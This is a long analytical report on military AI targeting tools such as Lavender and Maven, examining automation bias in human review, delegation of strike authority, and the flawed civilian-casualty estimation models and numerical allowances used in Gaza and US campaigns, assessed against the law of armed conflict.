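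Confidence affects how often people switch after AI advice. In the nine-country experiment, people with a perfect practice score switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong. A commander with years of experience may therefore be harder to sway than a new analyst, which helps when their own judgment is good. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly.

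Civilians can also die when people distrust a system that is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

According to the leaks about Minab, people in the same campaign both trusted Maven's recommendations too much and disregarded alerts about old intelligence. General trust or distrust of machines would not explain both mistakes. It seems more likely that people under pressure to deliver targets accepted the outputs that sped up their work and ignored those that would have slowed it down.

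### Long runs of correct suggestions

In the West Point and Holbrook experiments, the machine was wrong about half the time. No army would keep a targeting program that inaccurate, but reviewers can become worse at catching mistakes when a program is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

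Suppose an officer reviews 60 names a day and one name in a hundred is wrong. On more than half of days, the list will contain no wrong names. He does the same work every day, usually finds nothing, and learns from experience that checking is a waste of time. When a wrong name comes up, it follows dozens or hundreds of right ones and probably looks much like them.

A weak check makes this worse, because the officer judges the program by the errors he notices. At the 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender, a day's list of 60 names would contain about six mistakes. An officer who catches one mistake in five would notice about one a day and conclude that the program was right 98 percent of the time, and he might then check even less. B. thought Lavender was usually right, but he could learn little about its error rate by listening for a woman's voice.

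Short experiments like the West Point test, which took a median of 12 minutes, can't show how people's checking changes over months. Some evidence from outside the military suggests that people check less as they keep using a system. Defense One (2026) reported a finding by researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results.

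### Time, caseload and lawyers

None of these experiments measured what happens when the same reviewer gets 20 seconds instead of ten minutes, or 200 cases a day instead of 20. None used military legal advisers, whose work differs from the tasks in the experiments. A lawyer has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and whether a precaution is missing, and often cannot check the answer against a picture. Legal training might make lawyers more sceptical of a file with little evidence. It might also lead them to treat the facts in the file as settled and argue only about the law.

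The case that speed makes review worse therefore rests on older research and on experience. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, point to radiologists whose diagnoses became less accurate when an AI system gave them false results. They also argue that people need time to understand a complicated situation, and that planners understand less of what a plan is based on if they did not develop it themselves. Some information cannot be gathered faster. For example, somebody has to watch a house over time to learn when civilians come and go. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the head of Central Command said that his forces had not had the luxury of time to do this.

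The experiments also leave out what operators are ordered or trained to do. In 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries twice fired at friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles. Stewart and Hinds cite an investigation that found operators had been trained to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with a bias in the operator. They doubt the reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds, and put more weight on the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If commanders had approved the lists in advance, as Abraham's sources say, an officer with no automation bias could still have passed the wrong names.

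### When an approval shows that somebody assessed the target

A person's approval is evidence of an individual assessment only if that person could have reached a different answer. The Protocol does not state this, but its duty to verify implies it. Verifying that a house is a military objective means finding out whether it is one, which is impossible if the procedure ends in approval whatever the facts are. The legal magazine JUSTICE lists automation bias as a challenge even though only a commander in the IDF can make the final decision to use force. Commanders need the formal power to refuse, but they will rarely use it if they have no information that could justify refusing.

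The reviewer needs information that could contradict the suggestion, enough time to examine it, and freedom to reject the suggestion. B. could reject a name if he heard a woman's voice. His approval is therefore evidence that he checked the target's sex, but not that anyone checked whether the man belonged to Hamas.

An officer's freedom to reject a target the software recommends depends partly on what happens to officers who do so. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that the legal and career consequences of a wrong choice strengthen the tendency to defer to software. An officer who wrongly rejects a name has ignored the program's advice and let an enemy go. If he mistakenly approves an attack on a civilian, he can say he followed the program's advice, and quite possibly nobody will ever discover the mistake.

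Software can also remove the alternative before the commander sees it, because the system determines which options reach the commander. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap". For example, if the screen shows only the house with rockets in its cellar, a commander may weigh that attack conscientiously and never learn of the similar store in the orchard.

Reviewers will miss some errors even when they have more time. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl gives the example of a program that looks for threats in how people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data. If the reviewer also finds the walk suspicious, the mistake will probably go unnoticed. Greipl thinks rules that give reviewers time and make them engage critically with the output may help, but are unlikely to be enough.

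Even a high rejection rate would not prove that reviewers were judging each case. Suppose ten names in a hundred are wrong and a distrustful officer rejects ten at random. On average he removes one wrong name and nine right ones, leaving nine wrong names among 90, so the list is still 10 percent wrong. The army would have to show that reviewers reject wrong names much more often than right ones, for example by including test cases whose answers it already knows.

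## Delegated strike authority and pre-approved target categories

Even after people have reviewed a target, an officer with strike authority, the power to approve an attack, must decide whether to hit it. In 2014 a small group of very senior Israeli air force officers generally made that decision for air strikes. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each strike and works 12 hours a day can decide on 48 strikes. Israel struck about 430 targets a day in the first five weeks of the 2023 war. To decide on that many, the military would have needed nine officers doing only this work for 12 hours every day.

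An army with too few generals can give strike authority to colonels. More people can then make decisions, so each strike may get more attention. A colonel who assesses 20 strikes in a 12-hour day has 36 minutes for each. He may also know the neighbourhood better than a general does. But he probably sees less of the intelligence, and he is less able to refuse when his superiors want more strikes.

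A commander can also approve a whole class of targets at once. For example, he can let crews attack any mobile rocket launcher in a certain district without asking him each time. This saves commanders more time than moving approval to any other rank, but whoever finds the launcher must make all the remaining checks.

A wider definition of who may be attacked makes it more tempting to delegate strike authority and pre-approve target categories, because it adds cases to decide. One officer deciding 48 cases a day would have needed more than two years to get through the 37,000 names on Lavender's list.

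Large air campaigns routinely combine approval of target classes with approval of individual targets. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes NATO's procedure for planned targets in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The alliance's governing council approves sets of targets, staff research and validate individual targets, and the commander of the operation then approves a ranked list. Before firing, the crew must confirm that what they see is the target on the list. Commanders can also use classes to reserve decisions for higher ranks. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a guide to targeting law in the Iran war, explains that armed forces keep restricted lists of lawful targets that need extra scrutiny or a higher rank's approval, because an attack could do serious civilian harm or have strategic consequences.

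### The order of 7 October 2023

The best-documented case of delegation is an order that the Israeli military issued immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The New York Times described the order in December 2024 after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select or vet targets. According to the summary in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on a wide range of military targets, even when a strike put up to 20 civilians at risk.

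The order also let the military strike rank-and-file militants, its least important human targets, at home among relatives and neighbours, and not only when they were alone outside. The military tightened the rules from November 2023, but they remained far more permissive than before the war.

On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger far more civilians than a mid-ranking officer was authorized to accept. If expected harm determined who had to approve a strike, a mid-ranking officer could still decide a case in which the harm looked modest but the target's identity was doubtful. For example, analysts might have mistaken a civilian who lived with a wife and two children for a junior fighter.

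Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the newspaper used the group's data to show the effect of the loosened rules. Airwars had documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That count cannot show how many of the strikes hit the homes of junior fighters, or the rank of the officers who approved them.

### The empty target bank and the demand for more

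The New York Times also reported that the military used up its existing target bank within days, even faster than in earlier wars. A force that runs out of targets can slow down, hit old targets again or find new ones. The order made it easier to find new ones, because it made a very large class of people eligible as targets whom analysts previously had little reason to research.

Analysts then had to supply names and places every day. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, the international law specialists Bo and Dorsey quote an Israeli official who told +972 Magazine that "there is no time to delve deep into the target" because superiors counted how many targets the staff generated. Another source said civilians were killed by shelling based on a rough phone location, when a little more work would have produced a better one. A third recalled that if an attack fell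 through, the team moved on to the next name, since another 36,000 were waiting.

The London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* cites a volunteer it calls David, who described similar pressure in his unit. The unit had only watched people until the war began, when the military turned it into a targeting unit. Many of the people it had been watching had no part in Hamas's military operations, but the unit now saw them as possible targets. David said his commander felt a need "to show some kind of success" so that the leadership would support the unit's work.

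These men describe superiors who rewarded output, but none mentions a fixed daily number, so "quota" may be too precise a word. An analyst in such a unit has a reason to prefer broad target classes and quick confirmations, even if nobody orders him to be less careful.

### The military's reply

The Israeli military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*, it also said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians and makes no effort to follow the law.

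The IDF's written procedures are firmer: they rule out strikes by category and require an individual assessment of each one.

This is compatible with much of what the newspaper reported. An order can lower the rank of the approving officer and add junior fighters to the permitted targets while still requiring someone to study each man, his house and his neighbours. The IDF's description even allows for early approval, because its procedures require precautions and a proportionality assessment after a commander approves a target and before anyone carries out the strike. A general approval at the start would do little damage if officers then made these checks properly.

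This account conflicts with that of Abraham's sources in *Lavender*, who said that a general approval of the program's lists replaced a proper check on each man. Bo and Dorsey quote an officer who said that with junior targets "the only question" was whether the expected collateral damage allowed an attack on the building. By that description, officers still made some assessment of harm but did not inquire further into who the man was. The conflicting accounts may both be accurate, for different headquarters. RUSI notes that Israeli targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders in Gaza. Giving strike authority to many more officers would tend to increase such differences.

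### Delegation in the US campaigns

Much less is known about who could approve strikes in Iran. The pace of attacks gave US commanders a reason to delegate approval. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reports that the United States and Israel are thought to have flown more attack sorties on 28 February 2026 than the roughly 1,300 the United States flew on the first day of serious fighting in 1991 and again in 2003.

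Defense Secretary Hegseth promised on 2 March that "no stupid rules of engagement" would affect the operation. The Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war* quotes a supporter who thought it good "to constrain the warfighter as little as possible". More than a dozen current and former national security officials, nearly all speaking anonymously, told ProPublica that the Trump administration had let lower-level officers authorise lethal force and had broadened the categories of target. They were describing its policy in general. ProPublica also found that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, though a handful of posts were refilled for the Iran campaign, so officers with new authority had fewer specialists to consult.

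Looser rules of engagement are not necessarily unlawful because, as Just Security explains, such rules often add limits that the law does not require, such as excluding certain categories of target or requiring a senior officer's approval. It is unclear from Hegseth's slogan whether he dropped only those extra limits. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that in June Admiral Cooper sent his commanders a memo on protecting civilians, which his spokesman described as a general reminder. Such a reminder does not change who can approve a strike.

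The most specific report of delegation concerns a pause in the fighting, when US officials told Fox News that commanders in the Gulf could now strike Iranian forces preemptively, after Iran had fired on American warships and sent fast boats against merchant shipping (relayed in Yeshiva World's *Countdown to Conflict*). A guest commentary for RUSI calls this kind of arrangement pre-delegated authority, in which a commander on the spot is given discretion in advance to use his forces within set rules. The reason here was the speed of the threat, not the number of targets. A captain with fast boats closing in cannot wait for headquarters, but he can see the boats and judge what they are doing.

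The RUSI commentary also defends making some decisions well before an operation. Before the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, planners worked out how many bombs each bunker needed. The commentary argues that such planning moves human judgment to the point "where it can be exercised properly". This argument is convincing for a few fixed, buried sites, but less so for thousands of targets, some of which may have changed since the planners looked at them, as the school in Minab had.

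Israel apparently did a lot of this early work for the 2026 war. Hvylya's *Israel gives AI more autonomy in target generation than any US commander*, summarising The Economist, reports that Israeli planners brought a bank of thousands of Iranian targets, each already matched with munitions. A European general familiar with both countries' operations said that Israel gave its software more autonomy in generating targets than the general would ever have been given.

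Alhurra, citing CNN and the Wall Street Journal, reports that General Caine told the president that available targets and munitions were running low. There is no report that the United States widened its target categories for this reason, as Israel had done in Gaza.

An earlier US air campaign, in Somalia, shows what broader permission to strike may look like. ProPublica cites 21 US strikes there in 2024, with 189 deaths. For the first year of Trump's second term, it cites figures from the think tank New America of at least 125 strikes and up to 359 deaths. The average fell from nine deaths per strike to about three. Commanders may have begun to approve attacks on smaller groups and less important individuals, though the averages alone cannot prove it.

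The US military said it aimed one of those strikes, in September 2025, at a weapons dealer for the armed group al-Shabaab. Villagers said the missile killed Omar Abdullahi, an elder known for settling disputes between clans. Even a real weapons dealer would not automatically be a lawful target. Just Security lists carrying weapons to fighters at the front as direct participation in hostilities, but general contributions to a war effort do not count. Unless the dealer belonged to al-Shabaab, somebody had to find out what he was doing and when.

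### Approving rocket launchers as a class

The law does not reserve strike authority for any rank. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that only high commands could realistically carry out the duties in article 57. Sari reports that most states now reject that view. The British military manual places responsibility on anyone with some discretion over how the attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative.

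An order must therefore leave discretion to somebody who can examine the target. Suppose a general approves a class of targets and forbids junior officers to question individual cases. The officers cannot act on what they see, and the general has never seen the targets, so nobody verifies them even if everyone follows the procedure.

Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirms that the person or object about to be hit is the one that passed these tests. A commander can do most of the legal work for a class of targets in advance, but confirmation has to wait until there is a specific person or object to attack.

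Suppose a commander approves attacks on any mobile rocket launcher in a district for the next 24 hours. Launchers are military by nature, so crews need not establish that again for each strike. At noon a drone operator sees a long vehicle with tubes on its back. The operator must find out whether it is a launcher or a lorry carrying pipes, and someone must check what is around it. If it is in an empty field, the expected civilian harm may be nil, and the standing approval has not weakened the assessment. If it is parked beside a clinic, the officer in charge has to consider waiting until it drives away or using a smaller weapon, and then weigh the remaining expected harm against the value of destroying this launcher. A careful commander would let crews fire on their own authority only where they expect no civilian harm, and require them to refer all other strikes for approval.

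Class approvals work best when the feature that makes a target lawful is also one that crews or sensors can detect. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library of those from hostile air defence systems, and dives onto a match. The signal it detects defines the class. Identification is less certain when a munition recognises vehicles by features learned from images, because a harmless vehicle may share those features.

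Courts and military manuals support requiring a check on each target. In Dragomir Milošević, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that attacks were not lawful merely because they fell in areas of a military character, and that civilians and combatants must be distinguished case by case. The Danish and Norwegian manuals both state that a target's place on an approved list is not enough, and that the attacker must keep reassessing the target until the attack. Sari also cites the ICRC's view that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions.

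### Why the homes of junior fighters are different

The Israeli order, as reported, also applied to a class of targets, rank-and-file militants at home. Under Israel's interpretation of the law, members of Hamas's military wing are lawful targets, so a commander may settle that legal question for the whole class. An officer must still establish that each man is a member and that he is in the house, and neither fact is visible from the air as a launcher is.

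Striking a fighter at home raises a further difficulty, because the building and everyone else in it count as expected harm. Civilians are usually near a fighter who is at home in the evening, but may not be near a launcher, so the order applied in the setting where a proportionality assessment mattered most.

The military advantage of killing a junior fighter is also smaller and varies more from case to case. Just Security notes that killing a senior military leader can justify more civilian harm than killing a low-level fighter. The New York Times described a strike that killed, without warning, a senior commander of Islamic Jihad and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. Lawyers could argue about whether his importance justified that harm. It would be far harder to justify for a junior fighter, and the case would depend on whether he was due to launch rockets that night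 or had spent the war guarding a store.

The proportionality rule applies to each attack, so an average for a class of targets cannot replace an assessment of each strike. Suppose ten junior fighters are of equal value to their group. Five live alone, and an attack on any of the other five would kill eight relatives, so the average is four deaths per strike. Even if a commander could justify four deaths for such a target but not eight, an approval based on the average would cover all ten strikes, and five of them would be unlawful.

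Officers must also ask whether they could attack the man somewhere else. Before the order, the military could strike such men only when they were alone outside, so at least sometimes it had an alternative to striking them at home. Bo and Dorsey quote an intelligence officer who said the army bombed the men at home "as a first option" because it was easier. Ease can be a military consideration, but it carries little weight against the lives of a family.

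The Israeli army may also have chosen weapons by target category. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that the army used unguided bombs on people whom one intelligence officer called "garbage targets", because it did not want to spend expensive bombs on them. A shortage of guided bombs is a legitimate reason to ration them, but article 57 requires a choice of means for each attack. If a rule assigns unguided bombs to junior men, that choice is made before anyone knows who else lives in the building.

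A strike on a junior fighter at home may still be lawful. If officers have confirmed who he is, his family has left and a small bomb is enough, the attack may be proportionate. Officers can only know this by checking the particular house.

### Whether a person must select each target

Sari's paper is mainly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Gospel, Lavender and Maven are not autonomous weapons, because a person decides on each strike. But an officer who approves names without examining them lets the program select the targets in practice, so it matters whether the law allows this.

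The ICRC holds that only people may make the legal judgments an attack requires. Before activating an autonomous weapon, they must therefore assess the legality of every strike it could carry out, which is feasible only if they tightly limit the area, the duration and the types of target. Sari replies that there is no particular target to verify at the moment of activation. If only people may verify targets, and they must verify each one, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and neither the ICRC nor most states believe that.

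Sari concludes that article 57 requires a person or a machine to verify each target to the proper standard, but does not require a human to do every part of the work. One supporting argument is weak. Sari reads "ceux qui" ("those who") plan an attack, in the French text, as not limited to natural persons, but the drafters of 1977 can hardly have had software in mind. The argument about timing is much stronger. The ICRC could answer that a person can judge well enough in advance when the class of targets is narrow and no civilians are present, as with missiles approaching a warship, but that answer would not apply to flats in a city.

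Sari's reading also limits what armies may delegate. Where people can feasibly check a target with more confidence than a machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to do so, other things being equal. Sari would allow complete delegation only where the system is reliable enough and the military harm from waiting for a human would outweigh the civilian lives saved by involving one. Even a few seconds of delay could be fatal when a missile is incoming, whereas an hour's delay usually does little military harm when the target is a junior fighter asleep at home.

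Proportionality sets a further limit. Sari notes near-universal agreement that current AI cannot make the contextual judgments the rule requires, and that nobody can make them until the specific target is known. So even if an army could trust its software to identify a man as a target, an officer would still have to consider who else was in the house with him.

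## Estimating civilian deaths and setting numerical allowances

An officer who has to judge proportionality quickly can compare an estimate of how many civilians the strike will kill with a casualty allowance, the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which an officer of a given rank may approve a strike. If the estimate is eight and the allowance is ten, the officer can approve the strike without calling anyone. The comparison takes seconds, so nearly all the work is in producing the estimate, and in Gaza the Israeli military found a much faster way to do that.

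Some published accounts give the number of civilians a strike is expected to kill, while others give the number it would endanger, which usually means everyone in the building. The two numbers are close if a bomb flattens the building, but a small missile through one window might endanger ten people and be expected to kill two. Neither number includes injuries or destroyed homes, although the proportionality rule covers both.

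### Counting the people in a building

According to +972 Magazine, Israeli intelligence staff in earlier wars spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house before an attack. The New York Times describes the most careful methods still used in 2023. Officers sometimes hacked a target's phone and listened to nearby conversations to learn who was with him. In some cases they could tell how many floors he had climbed. They also sometimes tried to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour.

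Seven officials and soldiers told the newspaper that officers often lacked the time or resources for this, especially when the target was a low-ranking fighter early in the war. Seventeen described a simpler model that officers routinely used instead. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. The military compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels and took the result as the share of residents who were still there. Officers then assumed that the people in any particular building had left at the same rate as their neighbours:

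estimate for a building = residents before the war × share of the sector's residents still there

+972 Magazine's sources said the calculation was automatic and sometimes produced fractions of a person. A soldier told The Washington Post about a slightly different version used in a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts inferred the number of people in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, and divided it by the number who normally lived there. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, the system showed a green light and the case could go to a commander for a decision.

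### A block of eight flats

Suppose 40 people lived in a block of eight flats before the war, and phone activity in the sector has since dropped to 20 percent of its old level. The model estimates that eight people remain. In fact, seven of the eight families have left, but the family of five on the ground floor has stayed and taken in 23 relatives whose homes were damaged, so there are 28 people in the building. An officer with an allowance of ten could approve the strike, although the true number would exceed even an allowance of 20.

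The estimate for a small house can leave out a whole family. If five people normally live there and the sector is at 8 percent of its usual population, the estimate is 0.4 of a person, which a busy officer may well read as zero.

Errors like these can occur even when the phone data are perfect. If 200 of the 1,000 residents remain in a sector of 100 houses that each had ten residents, every house gets an estimate of two. But if those 200 people have gathered in ten houses, with 20 in each, the other 90 are empty and the estimate is wrong for every house, even though the sector total is correct.

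A house picked at random would still have two people in it on average. But officers choose a house because they believe a particular man is inside, and anyone still in the sector must be in one of the ten full houses. Evidence that the target is at home should therefore raise the estimate from two people to 19 besides him. Nothing in the published descriptions of the model suggests that officers made this correction. Some fighters had presumably sent their families south and stayed behind alone, but an officer can only know this by checking the house.

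The phone data were flawed. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and Gaza's only power station had stopped working, so many people couldn't charge their phones. If half of the remaining residents have dead phones, the estimate is half what it should be. Locating a phone from the towers it can reach is also imprecise, so a phone may appear to be in a neighboring sector.

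The pre-war population figures may have been wrong too. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data, apparently published by mistake, for each of the 620 blocks in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census, which would leave out everyone born since. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for. The version of the formula that the soldier described to The Washington Post would also undercount children, because many have no phone. If analysts counted one person per phone, a district where half of the residents were young children would have looked half empty before anyone left.

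### The Malaka house

A strike on 16 November 2023 shows how wrong the model could be. The Israeli military told The New York Times that it was trying to destroy a tunnel on the edge of Gaza City. The strike hit a three-storey house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Two surviving brothers said that dozens of relatives had since moved in, and that 52 people were on the bottom two floors at the time. At least 42 people died by their count.

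Most people had left the neighbourhood by then, so the newspaper concluded that the model would have estimated only a handful of civilians in the house (3.2, for example, if a fifth of residents remained). The estimate that officers used is not public. Phone service had also failed across Gaza several hours before the strike, so even the slower method of tracing each resident's phone might have made the house appear empty. Watching the house from a drone would have been more likely to reveal the family.

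From November, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians, but according to internal assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks.

The IDF (2025) answered these criticisms in a statement on 26 January 2025. It described its methods of assessing harm as among the most advanced anywhere and said they "have had high accuracy rates", but gave no figures. It added that it uses other precautions where feasible, such as visual surveillance and careful timing. The IDF accepted that officers lacked the time or resources for some measures during certain phases of the war, but argued that those measures were therefore not feasible and that leaving them out broke no law.

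The claim about accuracy is hard to assess because doing so requires comparing the estimates with what happened. Eleven officers involved in selecting targets told The New York Times that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army saved time by skipping its usual post-strike checks when the targets were junior fighters. The IDF could have tested the model another way, such as by watching a sample of houses from the air, but it has not said that it did.

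If tracing the residents' phones took 90 minutes per target, 54 people working 12-hour shifts could have done it for all of the roughly 430 targets that Israel struck each day in the first five weeks. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. That number alone does not show that the checks were feasible, because the work needs specialists and a functioning phone network. But many of the 430 targets were not homes, and checking only the most crowded homes would have taken few soldiers.

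### Israel's four risk levels

Once officers have an estimate, the allowance determines who can approve the strike. Israeli military protocols have four levels of risk to civilians, according to The New York Times. Level Zero forbids putting any civilian at risk. Level One allows up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to 20. The order of 7 October 2023 made Level Three the standard.

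| Period | What the rules allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier wars with Hamas | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian harm; sometimes up to five deaths, rarely ten or more |
| From 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike |
| From 5 November 2023 | Special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat |
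| By late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all strikes endangering more than ten, except on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Even after the tightening, mid-ranking officers could approve most strikes that endangered ten people or fewer. Tal Mimran, the former Israeli government adviser on targeting, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for each high-level militant.

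+972 Magazine's sources give similar numbers but disagree about the dates. One said officers could kill up to 20 civilians with each junior fighter in the first weeks, and another said 15. B., the officer who described the 20-second check, recalled a limit of 15 in the first week, though he said officers hardly counted people then because they couldn't tell who was at home. He said the limit then fell to five and later rose again. The New York Times does not report that drop. The two accounts may describe different units, or B. may have been following a local instruction. Sources also disagree about how long the bombing of junior fighters went on. E., another officer, said it stopped after a week or two to save bombs, while A. said the permissive policy lasted for most of his service.

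The reported numbers were much higher for senior commanders. An officer called D. said there was a calculation of "how many for a brigade commander, how many for a battalion commander". B. said his colleagues knew they would kill more than 100 civilians when they bombed the commander of the Shuja'iya Battalion on 2 December 2023. Another source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. The two figures each come from a single strike, so they do not show whether either rank had a standing allowance or how large it was.

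The IDF denies that it ever authorised an attack expected to endanger more than 100 people if the attack "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander". Because of the word "only", the denial would not cover a strike on both a commander and the tunnel beneath him, however many civilians officers expected to kill. The IDF says it did strike senior figures while they were operating with other fighters from important military sites, despite the possibility of multiple casualties.

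Israel said its attack on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 killed Ibrahim Biari, a battalion commander, along with other fighters, and destroyed tunnels under the buildings. Airwars counted at least 126 civilian deaths. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, argues that planners must have expected a very high toll, since the camp was exceptionally crowded and the bombs were large. He also argues that if collapsing the tunnels was part of the military advantage, the planners had to count the people in buildings that would fall with them. He concludes that Israel accepted several times as many civilian deaths as the United States and Britain had in any operation against Islamic State.

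### The American cut-off value

The United States had a similar device, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. It grew out of a strike that was not carried out on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A Predator drone had found a man outside his house whom officers had identified as the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. According to Defense Daily, a military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and the man drove away. Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator cell, recalled that Central Command held a conference some months later to set limits in advance, so that if the limit was six and four bystanders were present, the general could strike without a dispute with the lawyer.

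When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the limit on expected civilian deaths in a strike was 30. According to a former officer cited in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), it went as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq from 2007 and was nine in Afghanistan in 2010. The limit determined which level of commander had to approve a strike, according to a former US official cited in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, so a strike expected to exceed it was not necessarily forbidden.

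During the war against Islamic State, the civilian casualty allowance for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, Gersten said. Defense Daily writes that it stayed at zero for most targets until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. But in April 2016 officials had already told Military Times that the military allowed up to ten civilian casualties in several areas, on a sliding scale that depended on the target's value and location. The higher number might apply to a single city block in Ramadi for a few hours, which is much narrower than applying one number to every junior fighter in Gaza.

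Gersten also said that when he needed a higher value, such as 15, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for it, and "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. By this account, referring a strike to a superior added little scrutiny, though having to wake a four-star general may still have discouraged officers from making weak requests.

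The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the value had been neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion and later advised the Dutch organisation PAX, thought the value served little purpose because nobody checked the predicted deaths against the actual deaths. His own team had used very old census figures.

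A strike in Mosul in March 2017 illustrates the weakness he described. A US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building where the military later found that Islamic State had planted explosives. More than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside, so even the lowest allowance for civilian deaths would not have prevented it. The investigating officer wrote that the general would have refused the strike if he had known.

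Others regretted the change. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the value was lower. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that a number forces commanders to discuss which casualties are acceptable. But David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a value of zero was far stricter than the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

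The US military continued to estimate civilian casualties after it dropped the cut-off value. A syllabus that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) issued in August for their collateral damage course still lists a casualty estimation worksheet. Garlasco said that a broader programme of civilian harm mitigation, with trained teams, casualty tracking and investigations, had replaced the number. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that cuts to that work had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that the cuts contributed to more civilian casualties. US forces therefore attacked Iran without the cut-off value in their published doctrine and without much of the programme that was meant to improve on it.

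### Why one number cannot fit every target

Suppose planners expect 12 civilian deaths from each of three strikes. The first would kill a brigade commander directing an offensive, the second a crew about to fire rockets at a city, and the third a warehouse guard. All three are within an allowance of 20. A reasonable commander might approve the strike on the crew and hesitate over the one on the brigade commander, but would surely refuse the one on the guard.

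An allowance limits the expected civilian deaths but does not account for the military advantage of an attack. Twenty deaths cannot be equally acceptable when the target is a guard and when it is a senior commander. An officer who checks only whether the estimate is below an allowance of 20 has therefore not made the comparison between harm and advantage that the proportionality rule requires.

Setting a different allowance for each rank, as D. described, or using the American sliding scale brings the number closer to the legal test. But rank is only a rough guide to military advantage. A battalion commander who has lost contact with his men may matter less that day than a junior fighter with an anti-tank missile near a column of troops. According to A., the allowance of 20 covered anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, so the same number applied to the junior fighter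 with the missile and to one who had gone home months ago.

An allowance can also distract officers from precautions. If a strike tonight would kill 14 civilians and the same strike tomorrow morning would kill two, both are below an allowance of 20, but the law requires the attacker to wait if that is feasible. Lattimer reports that a main worry about the American values was that an upper limit obscured the duty to minimise harm.

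Errors in the estimate change how many civilians an allowance puts at risk. If a model counts only half of the civilians present, an officer with an allowance of 20 can approve a strike that endangers 40. An army that raises its allowance and adopts a cruder way of counting at the same time, as Israel reportedly did in October 2023, cannot know how much it has raised the real limit.

### The Israeli reply and Dorsey's criticism

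The IDF says that the New York Times misunderstood its thresholds. According to the IDF, a threshold may require a higher-ranking commander to approve an attack when estimated civilian deaths exceed a certain number, but it does not set an acceptable number of deaths. The IDF says that every commander must still assess whether the particular attack would be proportionate, and that no regulation removes this duty. It calls such thresholds standard practice in Western militaries.

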